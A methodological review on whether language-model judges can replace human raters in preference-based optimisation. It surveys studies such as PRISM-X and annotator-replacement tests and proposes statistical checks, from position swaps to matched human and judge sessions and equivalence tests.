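*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four chatbots built on Meta's Llama models. The first was the unmodified model. The second was fine-tuned on everybody's earlier ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a learned code for each user. The fourth had a description of the user in its prompt.

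Participants completed four trials on different themes, such as personal values or emotional wellbeing. In each trial, a participant typed an opening message and saw answers from four chatbots in random positions. The participant continued the four conversations side by side for at least two minutes, then rated and ranked the chatbots without knowing which was which.

GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each participant. Its prompt contained that participant's demographics, description of how a chatbot should behave, and account of their values. In the judgement condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the dynamic condition, it received only the theme, held its own conversations with the four chatbots, and ranked those. The dynamic condition is closer to an optimisation session, because the oracle's early actions affect what it judges later.

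After removing trials with technical errors, Kirk and colleagues had 1,855 matched trials from 497 participants. They measured individual agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of chatbot pairs ordered the same way in two rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. Random rankings score 0 on average. For comparison, they converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and checked it against the ranking the participant gave in the same trial.

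| | GPT-4o judges her conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | Her ratings against her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average scores for the chatbots | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Mean Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Pairs in the same order, calculated from τ | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Favourite chatbot identified | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The figure of 0.57 comes from comparing ratings and a ranking that each participant gave within minutes of each other, about the same conversations, so it is not a retest. Participants might agree with themselves less a week later. The figure is also a harsh standard for the dynamic condition, because the chatbots would give a participant different answers if she repeated the trial, and her ranking could change for that reason alone.

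Different opening topics don't seem to explain the weaker result in the dynamic condition, because the results were about the same when GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message.

### Good averages and poor individual predictions

Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. A simulator that picks 60 of the 100 at random to assign A, and assigns B to the rest, gets the overall split right but on average matches the preferences of only 52 people. Errors about individuals cancel in the overall split as long as they are equally common in both directions.

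People in PRISM-X disagreed a lot about the chatbots. The individually tuned chatbot was ranked first about 33% of the time, the one tuned on pooled ratings 31%, the unmodified model 20%, and the one with a description in its prompt 16%. These percentages are calculated from the odds of being ranked first, which were 1.7, 1.6 and 0.8 times those of the unmodified model for the individually tuned, pooled and prompted chatbots. Someone who ignored the participant and always named the most popular chatbot would be right about a third of the time, as often as GPT-4o in the dynamic condition.

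The same calculation works for whole rankings if they follow a Plackett-Luce model (the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings) with these odds. Always giving the population's order would then produce a mean τ of roughly 0.22 (the published odds are rounded), the same as GPT-4o achieved by reading the participant's own conversations. GPT-4o identified the favourite more often than a constant guess would, so its rankings contain some information about the particular trial, but much of its success could come from recognising which chatbots are popular.

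The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because they compare only four chatbots, two of which were clearly more popular than the others. A shared preference for longer answers may also have raised the correlations. The first answers averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned chatbots, 306 for the unmodified one and 262 for the one with a description in its prompt. Ranking the chatbots by length alone would give the same order as people did, apart from a tie at the top. For both people and GPT-4o, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of first place by about 1.15.

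Whether the good averages are enough depends on whose preferences the optimiser is meant to satisfy. If it chooses a default for a large population, it needs the average. For that purpose, these results are encouraging when the choice is between a few clearly different options, but less so when the options are close, because GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two chatbots in the judgement condition.

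An optimiser for one person relies on predictions of her individual answers. At 61% agreement, about 12 of the model's 30 answers would differ from hers. If each answer matched hers independently with that probability, the first five would all match in only 8% of sessions, so the optimiser would soon be selecting different questions from those in a session with her. The model-driven and human-driven sessions could still end at similar settings, but only if the errors didn't consistently push the search in one direction.

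When people have similar tastes, a recommendation for the average user may suit an individual nearly as well as one based on her own answers. In PRISM-X, participants rated the individually tuned chatbot only 1.46 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the one tuned on pooled ratings.

### Position and feedback

If position had no effect, the four display positions, A to D, would each get 25% of first places. People's choices were close to this, with 24.1% for position A, 23.2% for B, 24.1% for C and 28.6% for D. GPT-4o gave position A 33.8% and position D 15.0% in the judgement condition, and 44.9% and 7.2% in the dynamic condition.

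GPT-4o preferred the first position over the last by 0.8 log-odds when it judged the participant's conversations and by 1.8 when it judged its own. People preferred the individually tuned chatbot over the unmodified model by only 0.5. The order was random, so the position bias helped every chatbot equally on average, which is one reason it did not invalidate the average scores. If an optimiser always showed its current best setting first, the bias would consistently favour that setting.

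The conversations also covered different topics. GPT-4o tended towards general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only people brought up some politically sensitive topics, such as abortion and immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues used an automated grader to score each user's messages from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
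| Sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement) | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the user profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The chatbots' answers to simulated users scored 1.25 points higher for being opinionated, 0.85 higher for being specific and 0.41 higher for sycophancy than their answers to human users. GPT-4o was therefore ranking different answers from the ones people had ranked.

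Kirk and colleagues then tested whether one side's sycophancy predicted the other side's in the next turn, controlling for how sycophantic the other side had already been. In human conversations, more sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other, so flattery tended to escalate. The coefficient was 0.06 from chatbot to user and 0.15 from user to chatbot. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the chatbot-to-user coefficient was still 0.06, but the user-to-chatbot coefficient was −0.08, meaning that the chatbot tended to become less flattering when the simulated user became more so.

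Unlike a photo filter, LILO reacts to what its user writes. Its language model reads the decision maker's prose before writing the next questions, so an unnaturally polite and talkative simulated user could change what the system asks.

These results are for GPT-4o with a fairly simple prompt. Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators that other researchers have trained to behave like users, and current models may also do better.

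### Adding random mistakes

An early attempt to make simulated answers more human was to add random mistakes. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues released AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators for testing methods of training chatbots. People's labels vary more than a model's, so AlpacaFarm reversed a quarter of the simulated labels at random. Kirk and colleagues describe it as an early measure of how well simulated judgements can approximate human feedback.

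Training on simulated labels with these flips reproduced over-optimisation, which also occurs with human labels. The learned reward keeps rising as training continues, but the answers start to get worse. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt without flips did not reproduce this decline.

Random flips imitate the amount of human inconsistency, which may be enough to reproduce this kind of training failure. But they would only weaken a directional bias, such as GPT-4o's preference for the first position, without reversing it.

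### Real and simulated users of a writing assistant

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compares people and GPT-4o as users of a system that adapts after every response. The system summarises an article, the user edits the summary to suit an audience such as children, and the system uses the edits when it writes the next summary. Preference-based optimisation has the same loop between answers and new proposals, but its users compare options instead of editing texts.

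They compared two ways of learning from the edits with a baseline that did not learn from them. The in-context method puts the last five pairs of original and edited summaries into the prompt. The rolling method keeps a written list of the user's apparent preferences and updates it after each edit. The main measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and is higher when the user changes less.

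In the simulation, GPT-4o was both the system and the user. It worked through 20 Wikipedia articles for each of four audiences, and Gröner and Chiou ran every combination of audience and system three times. For the human experiment, they used ten articles and two audiences. They recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. Of the remaining 30, nine used the baseline, 13 used the in-context method and eight used the rolling method.

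With simulated users, both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, only the rolling method improved significantly between the first summary and the last. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call the rolling method better, because all eight people in that group seemed to have simply cut sentences, and some responses showed signs of fatigue. The groups are also too small to conclude that the in-context method doesn't help people. A researcher who had only the simulation results would have recommended both methods with more confidence than the human data justify.

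People and GPT-4o also produced different texts for children.

| Edited summaries for children | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o simplified the language more than people did but left the text almost twice as long. Its text had a lower share of distinct words, partly because longer texts repeat more words. The differences were much smaller when the audience was managers.

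The simulated users also tended to edit too much. Normally, GPT-4o first decided whether a summary needed any changes. When Gröner and Chiou removed this step, it rewrote summaries too readily and the scores got worse. Sixteen human participants left the first summary unchanged, which suggests that people had the opposite tendency. Excluding these participants probably makes the human group look more like the simulated one, although Gröner and Chiou found that less strict exclusions did not significantly change their conclusions.

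Using GPT-4o in both roles may have made the simulation too easy. The system's default summaries for managers, for example, were already close to what the simulated user wanted. Human users mostly shortened the summaries, and the system had trouble learning this. It correctly noted that a user had made a summary much shorter, but didn't write shorter ones afterwards.

### Optimisers tested only on simulated users

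In other studies, no people answered the queries. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) presents ED-PBRL, a method that learns a user's taste in images. It designs four sources of image prompts so that choices between their images reveal as much as possible about the user's utility, which it models as a weighted sum of image features. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini received a description of a style, such as "futuristic" or "watercolor", and picked the best match from four images.

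After 300 choices, the fitted utility predicted about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's choices on new sets of images, compared with 25% for random guessing. With far fewer choices, it did about as well, but a utility learned from random queries got worse. The 60% measures agreement with the same model's later choices, so it shows that the method can recover a taste efficiently but doesn't show that any person has that taste. The model was also given its taste in words, whereas real users often can't describe what they like.

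The main version of ED-PBRL fixes its design before collecting any answers. A researcher could therefore show people the same images later and compare their choices directly with the model's. In an adaptive search, the model's earlier answers would have influenced which images it judged later.

*TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) optimises advertisements instead. Its program repeatedly edits a prompt for an image generator. Before each costly evaluation, a language model called the critic suggests edits, compares the resulting advertisements in pairs and keeps the winner. The evaluation then averages ratings from 200 simulated consumers. Each consumer is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions.

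After ten rounds, TextBO had raised the average rating by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.32 for a rival method called GEPA. The ratings came from 411 simulated consumers that neither method had used during the search. Using new consumers guards against overfitting to particular ones, but not to what Gemini tends to rate highly, because Gemini simulates all of them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the critic, which may favour TextBO. TextBO creates 25 candidates for every one it submits for evaluation, while the adapted version of GEPA creates one. TextBO therefore gains more if the critic and the evaluator rate the same candidates highly. With real consumers, the critic's picks could be worse predictions of what the evaluators prefer, and TextBO's lead could shrink. Kang and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that simulated preferences may differ from human ones, but argue that the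 simulated ones are still a valid basis for comparing methods.

### Are simulated users just another population?

That argument comes from Kang (2025), *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*. Kang claims that, under two conditions, replacing people with simulated users is equivalent to changing the population, like moving a test from New York to Jakarta. In each round $t$, a method submits $w_t$ and receives a result $o_t$. The conditions are as follows.

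- **Aggregate-only observation.** The method sees only the final result, such as an average rating, and not the individual answers or who gave them.
- **Method-blind evaluation.** The result depends only on what the method submitted, so that $P(o_t \mid \text{history}, w_t) = Q(o_t \mid w_t)$ for a fixed distribution $Q$.

If both hold, the probability of everything that happens in a test is

$$\prod_t \pi_t(w_t \mid \text{history})\; Q(o_t \mid w_t)$$

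where $\pi_t$ is the method's rule for choosing its next submission. Replacing people with simulated users changes $Q$ to some other distribution $Q'$ and leaves the rest of the formula alone. A change of population does the same, so the method cannot tell the difference. Kang also proves the converse, that the equivalence fails if either condition does.

An example shows why the first condition matters. Two panels have two voters each, and the result of a round is whether the voters disagree. In the first panel, each voter says yes to option 0 with probability 0.1 and to option 1 with probability 0.4. In the second, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Both panels disagree 18% of the time about option 0 and 48% of the time about option 1, so their results look identical. But a method that sees individual votes could submit option 0, then submit option 1 if the first voter said yes and option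 0 again otherwise. In the second round, the first panel would disagree 21% of the time and the second panel 45%.

The theorem is correct but guarantees less than the comparison with New York and Jakarta suggests. It does not require $Q'$ to resemble $Q$, and Kang says that the two sets of scores need not match. A program that rated advertisements by their number of red pixels would also meet both conditions. The best method for one population may not be the best for another, so testing with simulated users does not establish which method works best with people.

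The conditions allow adaptive search, because the formula lets each submission depend on all earlier results. The difficulty in a personal session is that the same user answers throughout. Suppose half of all users always prefer the warmer picture and half always prefer the cooler one. A randomly chosen user has a 50% chance of picking the warmer picture, but once she has done so, she is certain to pick the warmer one next time. The result depends on the history as well as the pair, so method-blind evaluation fails. A personal optimiser relies on this dependence to learn what she likes.

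The conditions can hold if we treat each user as a population of one. But then replacing a user with a simulated one is equivalent to running the session with somebody else, so the optimiser will recommend what that other person likes.

Other features of a session can break the second condition. A person may get tired, as some of Gröner and Chiou's participants seem to have done, and a language model may have its earlier answers in its context. If the program always shows the best setting so far first, the answer to a given pair depends on which of the two is currently the best. This problem disappears if the display order counts as part of the submission. A model that sees each pair in a fresh prompt can therefore satisfy the condition more easily than a person.

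Kang also calculates how many simulated users a comparison needs. If two options differ by $\Delta$ in average rating and individual ratings have standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of ranking the options wrongly is at most $\delta$ when the number of users is at least

$$L = \frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For a difference of 0.1 points, a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 1,200 users. It assumes independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread for both options.

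Adding simulated users makes the simulated average more precise, but it does not correct a difference between the model's preferences and people's. This counts against Kang and Yoganarasimhan's inference from this work that a large enough set of simulated users is as useful a benchmark as a field experiment. If Gemini's ratings favour one advertisement by 0.1 points and people's favour the other by 0.1, 1,200 simulated consumers will pick the one that people like less at least 95% of the time.

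## Which checks should be run before trusting a model-driven session?

A researcher can settle whether a judge can replace people by running matched sessions with both, but that takes hundreds of human answers. Simpler checks may rule the judge out first, so it makes sense to start with those that need only the judge, then collect some human answers, and run the matched sessions last.

### State whose utility counts

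The first step is to write down the human target, because it determines which human answers count as correct. If the optimiser adjusts one user's pictures, only that user's answers count. If it picks a default for all users, the researcher needs answers from a sample of them. If the language model stands in for human judges in a benchmark, the researcher needs to check whether it ranks the optimisers as people would.

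A pooled sample can hide a group with different tastes. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group that disagreed. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed a test of whether they could replace a human annotator, but those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. A researcher who cares about both groups has to test the judge on each separately.

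She should also fix the pass marks before seeing any results. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a faultless judge fails at least one of them 40% of the time.

### Checks that need only the judge

The test pairs should come from the task itself, since position bias can differ between tasks.

| Check | Data | Statistic | Warning sign | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Each pair in both orders | Pairs where the first place wins twice, against pairs where the second does | One count is much larger | Any taste for the options themselves |
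| Repeat the question | Same prompt about ten times per pair | Correlation between answers to the same pair | Close to 1, so that repeats add almost no evidence | Mistakes that the judge always repeats |
| Reword the question | Several prompts with the same meaning | Share of pairs whose majority winner changes | The winner depends on the wording | Errors common to all wordings |
| Plot order effects by gap | Both orders, with gaps from an independent source | Half the difference in log-odds between the orders | A slope or a change of sign | Random errors can also produce a slope |
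| Count cycles | All three pairs from sets of three options, in both orders | Share of sets that form a cycle | More cycles than the fitted model predicts | A consistent but wrong utility |
| Fix the content | One content in a short and a long version, or a plain and a formatted one | Log-odds of picking the longer or formatted version | Far from zero | Features that the optimiser is itself tuning |

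Random errors can produce cycles, so the researcher can fit a model that includes κ, simulate the same comparisons from it many times, and check whether the real judge produced more cycles than nearly all of the simulations.

Xu and colleagues, in their study of preference cycles, also measure departures from the Bradley-Terry model that are too small to form a cycle. Log-odds add up in this model, so a judge that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C 94% of the time. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but no utility function fits all three results. Their measure averages the divergence between the observed and predicted win rates over the three pairs.

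A judge that fails one of these checks may still be usable. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated κ of 1.42, so it would pick the first of two equally good options 81% of the time. An ordinary fit to its answers still recovered all of the best overviews, because the data contained every pair in both orders. However, fixing one bias leaves the others in place. In the same study, taking a majority vote over both orders recovered 61% of the best overviews, the same as counting wins, because it did not correct the bias toward elaboration.

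### Does the observation model fit the judge?

Some researchers apply the observation model for human preferences to language models unchanged. *SEED-SET* (2026), a system for testing the ethical behaviour of other systems, uses Chu and Ghahramani's probit likelihood for language-model evaluators "with the same assumptions".

A posterior predictive check can test those assumptions. The researcher fits the model, uses it to simulate new answers to the same questions, and compares a summary of the real answers with the same summary of the simulated ones. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) uses a table of how often each option beats each other option as the summary. It then computes how often the simulated data depart from the model's expected counts at least as much as the real data do. This share should be near 0.5 if the model is right, and a small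 value suggests that the model is inadequate. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (2020) describes several checks of this kind.

For a judge, the table has to count the two display orders separately. Suppose the judge sees one pair 20 times in each order, and A wins 14 times when shown first and 6 times when shown second. A model with equal utilities exactly predicts the combined count of 20 wins out of 40, but it also predicts 10 wins in each order. If the answers are independent, a difference this large between the orders would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

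*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) warns against using bar graphs for checking models of yes-or-no data, because even a model that gives every case the same probability can match the overall share of each answer. *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* (2026) calls this use of bar graphs a common mistake.

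Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a calibration plot based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm sorts the comparisons by predicted probability and averages neighbouring answers until the observed frequency never falls as the prediction rises. If the model gives A a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance in five comparisons, and A loses, wins, loses, wins and wins, the observed frequencies become 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. With enough data, the researcher can see whether the curve leaves the band expected from a perfectly calibrated model. She can also plot the remaining errors against display order or the difference in length to look for effects the model has left out.

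Säilynoja and colleagues recommend predicting each observation from a model fitted without it, so that no answer is used to predict itself. If the judge tends to repeat its answers, it is safer to leave out all answers about the same pair.

If the model fails because of display order, existing software offers alternatives. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) presents a package for Bayesian extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, including models with order effects and random effects.

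### Why a judge can pass and still have the wrong taste

The earlier judge, which adds a bonus for brightness to people's utility for a photo setting, would pass every check so far if it had no position bias, gave fresh answers, and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The fixed-content check doesn't apply to brightness because the optimiser is tuning it.

Real judges can also be consistent but agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open-weight judges each rated 300 responses three times. Their ratings were highly repeatable, but the better judge's correlation with the ratings of nine human annotators was only 0.34. Controlling for response length changed the correlations only modestly, so a preference for longer responses was not the main reason for the poor agreement.

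Adding more model judges doesn't correct for preferences they share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 42 judges on two benchmarks covering eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Combining judges moved the result towards the judges' shared opinion rather than the human one.

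*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same pattern with newer models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, but even the best of them, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human consensus. The study is small, but together with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, it suggests that more capable judges will not necessarily share people's tastes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) assesses consistency and agreement with people separately.

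### Which pairs should people label?

The human answers should cover both pairs that the search visited and random pairs from the whole range. The visited pairs show how the judge performs on the comparisons that determined the search. The random pairs include regions that the judge may have wrongly rejected early. The researcher should report accuracy on the two sets separately, because a judge that is right on easy random pairs and wrong on close visited ones can still have high overall accuracy.

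With these labels, she can compare how people and the judge respond to the same quality gap. She should estimate the gap from a separate set of human answers, because otherwise one chance error would affect both axes of the plot. The comparison also depends on whose wins she plots. In the next table, the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the brighter picture winning.

| Human utility of the brighter picture minus the darker | Person picks the brighter | Judge picks the brighter |
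|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
| −1 | 27% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| +1 | 73% | 88% |
| +2 | 88% | 95% |

The clear shift in the judge's curve nearly disappears if the researcher instead plots how often each oracle picks the *better* picture. At a gap of 1, people pick it 73% of the time and the judge 69%. At a gap of 2, the figures are 88% and 84%. The brightness bonus makes the judge more accurate when the better picture is brighter and less accurate when it is darker, so the errors mostly average out. Plotting a separate curve for each suspected feature avoids this averaging. If the judge's curve is steeper than the human one but still crosses 50% at a gap of zero, the judge is more decisive but not biased on that feature.

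### Do the disagreements follow a feature?

A utility fitted to the judge's labels is wrong when the judge's errors correlate with the utility's features, as Du and colleagues showed. To test for this, the researcher codes each label as 1 if the human or judge picked A and 0 otherwise. For each visited pair, she subtracts the human label from the judge's label and multiplies the result by the difference in the feature between A and B. She then averages over the pairs. An average clearly different from zero means the search will learn the wrong weight for that feature.

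This test needs a lot of data. In the earlier example with portraits and landscapes, an average of only 0.06 was enough to distort the fit. If both oracles' answers are close to coin tosses, detecting an average of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 1,100 pairs with one answer from each oracle, or about 550 if the judge's choice probabilities are known exactly. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.07, so a result near zero doesn't rule out an average of 0.06. The researcher should therefore test only a few features, named in advance. The test also misses any feature that nobody thought to measure.

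### How much agreement is possible?

People contradict themselves, so no judge can agree with them every time. To estimate the highest agreement a judge could reach, the researcher can ask the same people about some pairs again later, with the two options in swapped order. Kirk and colleagues used a related baseline in PRISM-X, comparing each participant's ratings with their ranking.

A person's agreement with herself is not quite an upper limit. Suppose she picks A 80% of the time whenever she sees a certain pair. Two of her answers agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases, but a judge that always picks A agrees with her 80% of the time. If $r$ is the share of repeated answers that agree, the best possible agreement for a judge is at most

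$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

provided that her answers are independent. A judge with 70% agreement would be slightly above her self-consistency here but well below what a perfect judge could reach.

The repeat should use the same kind of question. In PRISM-X, participants had the same favourite chatbot by rating and by the price they were willing to pay 72% of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time.

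For a population, averaging several people's answers can also mislead. The average contains less noise than one person's answers, so a judge will agree with it more easily than with any individual. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by comparing both the judge's answers and a held-out person's answers with the same average of two other people's.

### A formal test for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. It leaves out one annotator at a time and uses a paired t-test to check whether the judge represents the remaining annotators as well as the omitted annotator does, within a chosen margin. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to label every item.

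Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. For each item, their test draws three human labels and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares agreement within the original panel and the altered one, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge passes if the test rules out that the replacement increases human disagreement by more than 10%. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and less than 5% of those that were less accurate.

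Even a strong judge needs a new test for each task. On 20 real datasets, 18 language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompt. They passed in 95 with the best prompt for each combination, but that figure is optimistic because Omar and colleagues chose the prompt after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on the persuasion dataset.

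The test is least useful when people disagree, as they often do about the preferences that preference-based optimisation relies on, because its margin grows with disagreement. A judge that answers at random lowers a three-person panel's agreement $R$ by about $2R/3$, and the margin is $0.1(1-R)$, so the judge should pass when $R$ is below about 0.13. In simulations, random judges began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold. Agreement within a panel is also the wrong measure when the aim is to learn one person's taste.

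### Matched sessions

If the judge's labels agree well with people's, it is worth the extra effort to run whole sessions in matched pairs, one with people and one with the judge. The two sessions should differ only in the oracle, so they use the same candidate settings, first few pairs to compare, number of questions, observation model, random seed and randomised sequence of display orders. The questions may diverge after the first disagreement, and the researcher should let them, because she wants to measure the effect of that divergence.

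If the target is one user's utility, that user answers the human session, and the judge receives only the information about her that it would have in actual use. If the target is a population, people sampled from that population answer each human session. Several seeds are necessary because a single pair of sessions could end at similar or different settings by chance.

Some pairs should consist of two human sessions. These also diverge, because people's answers are partly random, and without this baseline the researcher might attribute ordinary variation to the judge.

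A simulation can be used to rehearse a session, as Gröner and Chiou did before their experiment with human participants. But they found that simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer. A rehearsal with a judge may therefore need fewer questions than a session with people.

### Score each utility on both oracles' answers

The sessions produce two learned utilities. The researcher then collects new answers on the same held-out pairs from people and from the judge, and measures how well each utility predicts each set of answers. The pairs should include random ones and ones from the regions that each session explored, all shown in both orders.

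For example, on the earlier slider, people's utility is $-4x^2$ and the judge's is $-4x^2 + x$. Suppose the held-out pairs are all ten pairs of the settings −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and each session has learned its own oracle's utility perfectly. The table gives the expected log loss, where lower is better.

| | People's answers | Judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from the human session | 0.35 | 0.39 |
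| Utility from the judge's session | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Each utility best predicts the answers of the oracle it was learned from, which is typical when the oracles differ in taste. If the utility from the judge's session predicted both the judge's and people's answers badly, the learning would have failed, perhaps because of too few questions or a poor observation model. If it predicted people's answers better than the utility from the human session did, the judge would be providing useful information that a short human session had missed.

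Accuracy would not have shown the difference in the example, because both utilities predict 82% of people's answers correctly. Log loss, by contrast, penalises even a difference in scale. A near-deterministic judge inflates every utility gap, so the researcher should first rescale each utility by one factor, estimated from human answers that she doesn't use for scoring.

### Labels, utilities and recommendations

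In the slider example, both utilities are highest at $x = 0$ on this coarse grid, so the difference between the judge's preferences and people's doesn't change which setting is chosen. The next table shows more extreme cases, with 20 settings whose true order of preference among people is known.

| Judge's ranking | Pairs in the same order as people's | Rank correlation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
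| People's order, but with their fifth choice moved to the top | 98% | 0.98 | Fifth best |
| People's favourite first, everything else reversed | 10% | −0.71 | Best |
| Same order, but with every gap doubled | 100% | 1.00 | Best |

Agreement on labels counts all pairs equally, but the recommendation depends only on which setting comes first. Errors among poor settings don't directly change the final recommendation, although they can misdirect the search. In the bottom row, the order is perfect but the probabilities are wrong, which matters if the researcher combines the judge's answers with people's. Du and colleagues similarly note that a more accurate model of rewards need not lead to better decisions.

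The last check is therefore to have people compare the two recommendations in both orders, without knowing which session produced which. When the target is one user, only she can make this comparison, ideally some time after her session so that she doesn't simply recognise her own choice.

### How many judgements does this take?

Suppose that people prefer the human-driven recommendation 60% of the time. To detect this with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher needs

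$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\times\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

independent judgements. The 0.1 in the denominator is the distance between 60% and 50%.

Judgements from the same person are usually correlated. With $m$ judgements per person and a correlation of $\rho$, the total number of judgements has to be multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$, the same factor as for a judge's repeated answers. With ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the researcher needs about 370 judgements from 37 people.

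| Judgements per person | People | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 37 | 370 |
| 50 | 23 | 1,150 |

The study needs at least 20 people, however many questions each person answers. A correlation of 0.1 is plausible only if the ten judgements are about different pairs of recommendations, such as those from different seeds. The correlation will be much higher if one person sees the same two pictures ten times.

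The number of seeds also limits the conclusion. If all 370 judgements compare the same two recommendations, they show which of those two is better, but not which oracle tends to produce better ones. When many people judge recommendations from a few seeds, the analysis must also allow for correlation between judgements that share a seed.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

A small study will usually find no significant difference, even when one exists. Suppose that 22 of 40 independent judgements favour the human-driven recommendation. That is 55%, and the difference from 50% is far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 70%, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for the human session.

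To show that the recommendations are about equally good, the researcher has to choose a margin in advance and test whether the preference share is within that margin of 50%. For a margin of 5 percentage points, she tests whether the share is above 45% and whether it is below 55%, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the share lies between 45% and 55%. With 10,000 judgements, a share of 51.5% would differ significantly from 50%, but the recommendations would still be equivalent by this standard.

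If the judge will replace people as a labeller, checking only the upper limit is enough, because there is no need to guard against a judge-driven recommendation that people like better. Omar and colleagues make this argument for their own test, which they call a non-inferiority test. Testing for equivalence in both directions suits a judge that stands in for people in a benchmark, where an oracle that is easier to satisfy than people can also distort the results. The table gives the number of independent judgements needed for 80% power if people truly have no preference.

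| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 215 |
| 5 points | 619 | 857 |

At ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, all of these numbers nearly double.

The margin should depend on how much quality the researcher would give up for a cheaper session. One way to set it is to compare the loss it allows with the human-driven recommendation's gain over the default setting. If people prefer that recommendation to the default 70% of the time, the gain is 0.85 log-odds. A margin of 10 points sounds small, but it allows people to prefer the human-driven recommendation to the judge-driven one up to 60% of the time, a loss of 0.41, or almost half of the gain. A margin of 5 points allows a loss of 0.20, or about a quarter. These calculations assume the Bradley-Terry model.

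### What to do with the results

The researcher can also use the judge only for screening, to remove poor settings before people choose among the rest. This works if the judge is reliable when settings differ widely in utility. Suppose its bias adds between 0 and $c$ to the utility of any setting. Then, on the judge's scale, the setting people like best is at most $c$ below the one the judge rates highest. If the researcher discards only settings that are more than $c$ below the top, she keeps the best one, provided she has estimated the judge's utilities well. If the judge is strongly biased, so many settings may remain that screening saves little work.

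| Evidence | Decision | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The final comparison meets the margin over several seeds, and the judge's session predicts people's held-out answers about as well as the human session does | Use the judge | Keep sending a few random pairs to people |
| The judge's errors follow display order or a known feature, and a correction learned from anchor labels improves predictions of new human answers | Correct the judge | Repeat the final comparison with the corrected judge |
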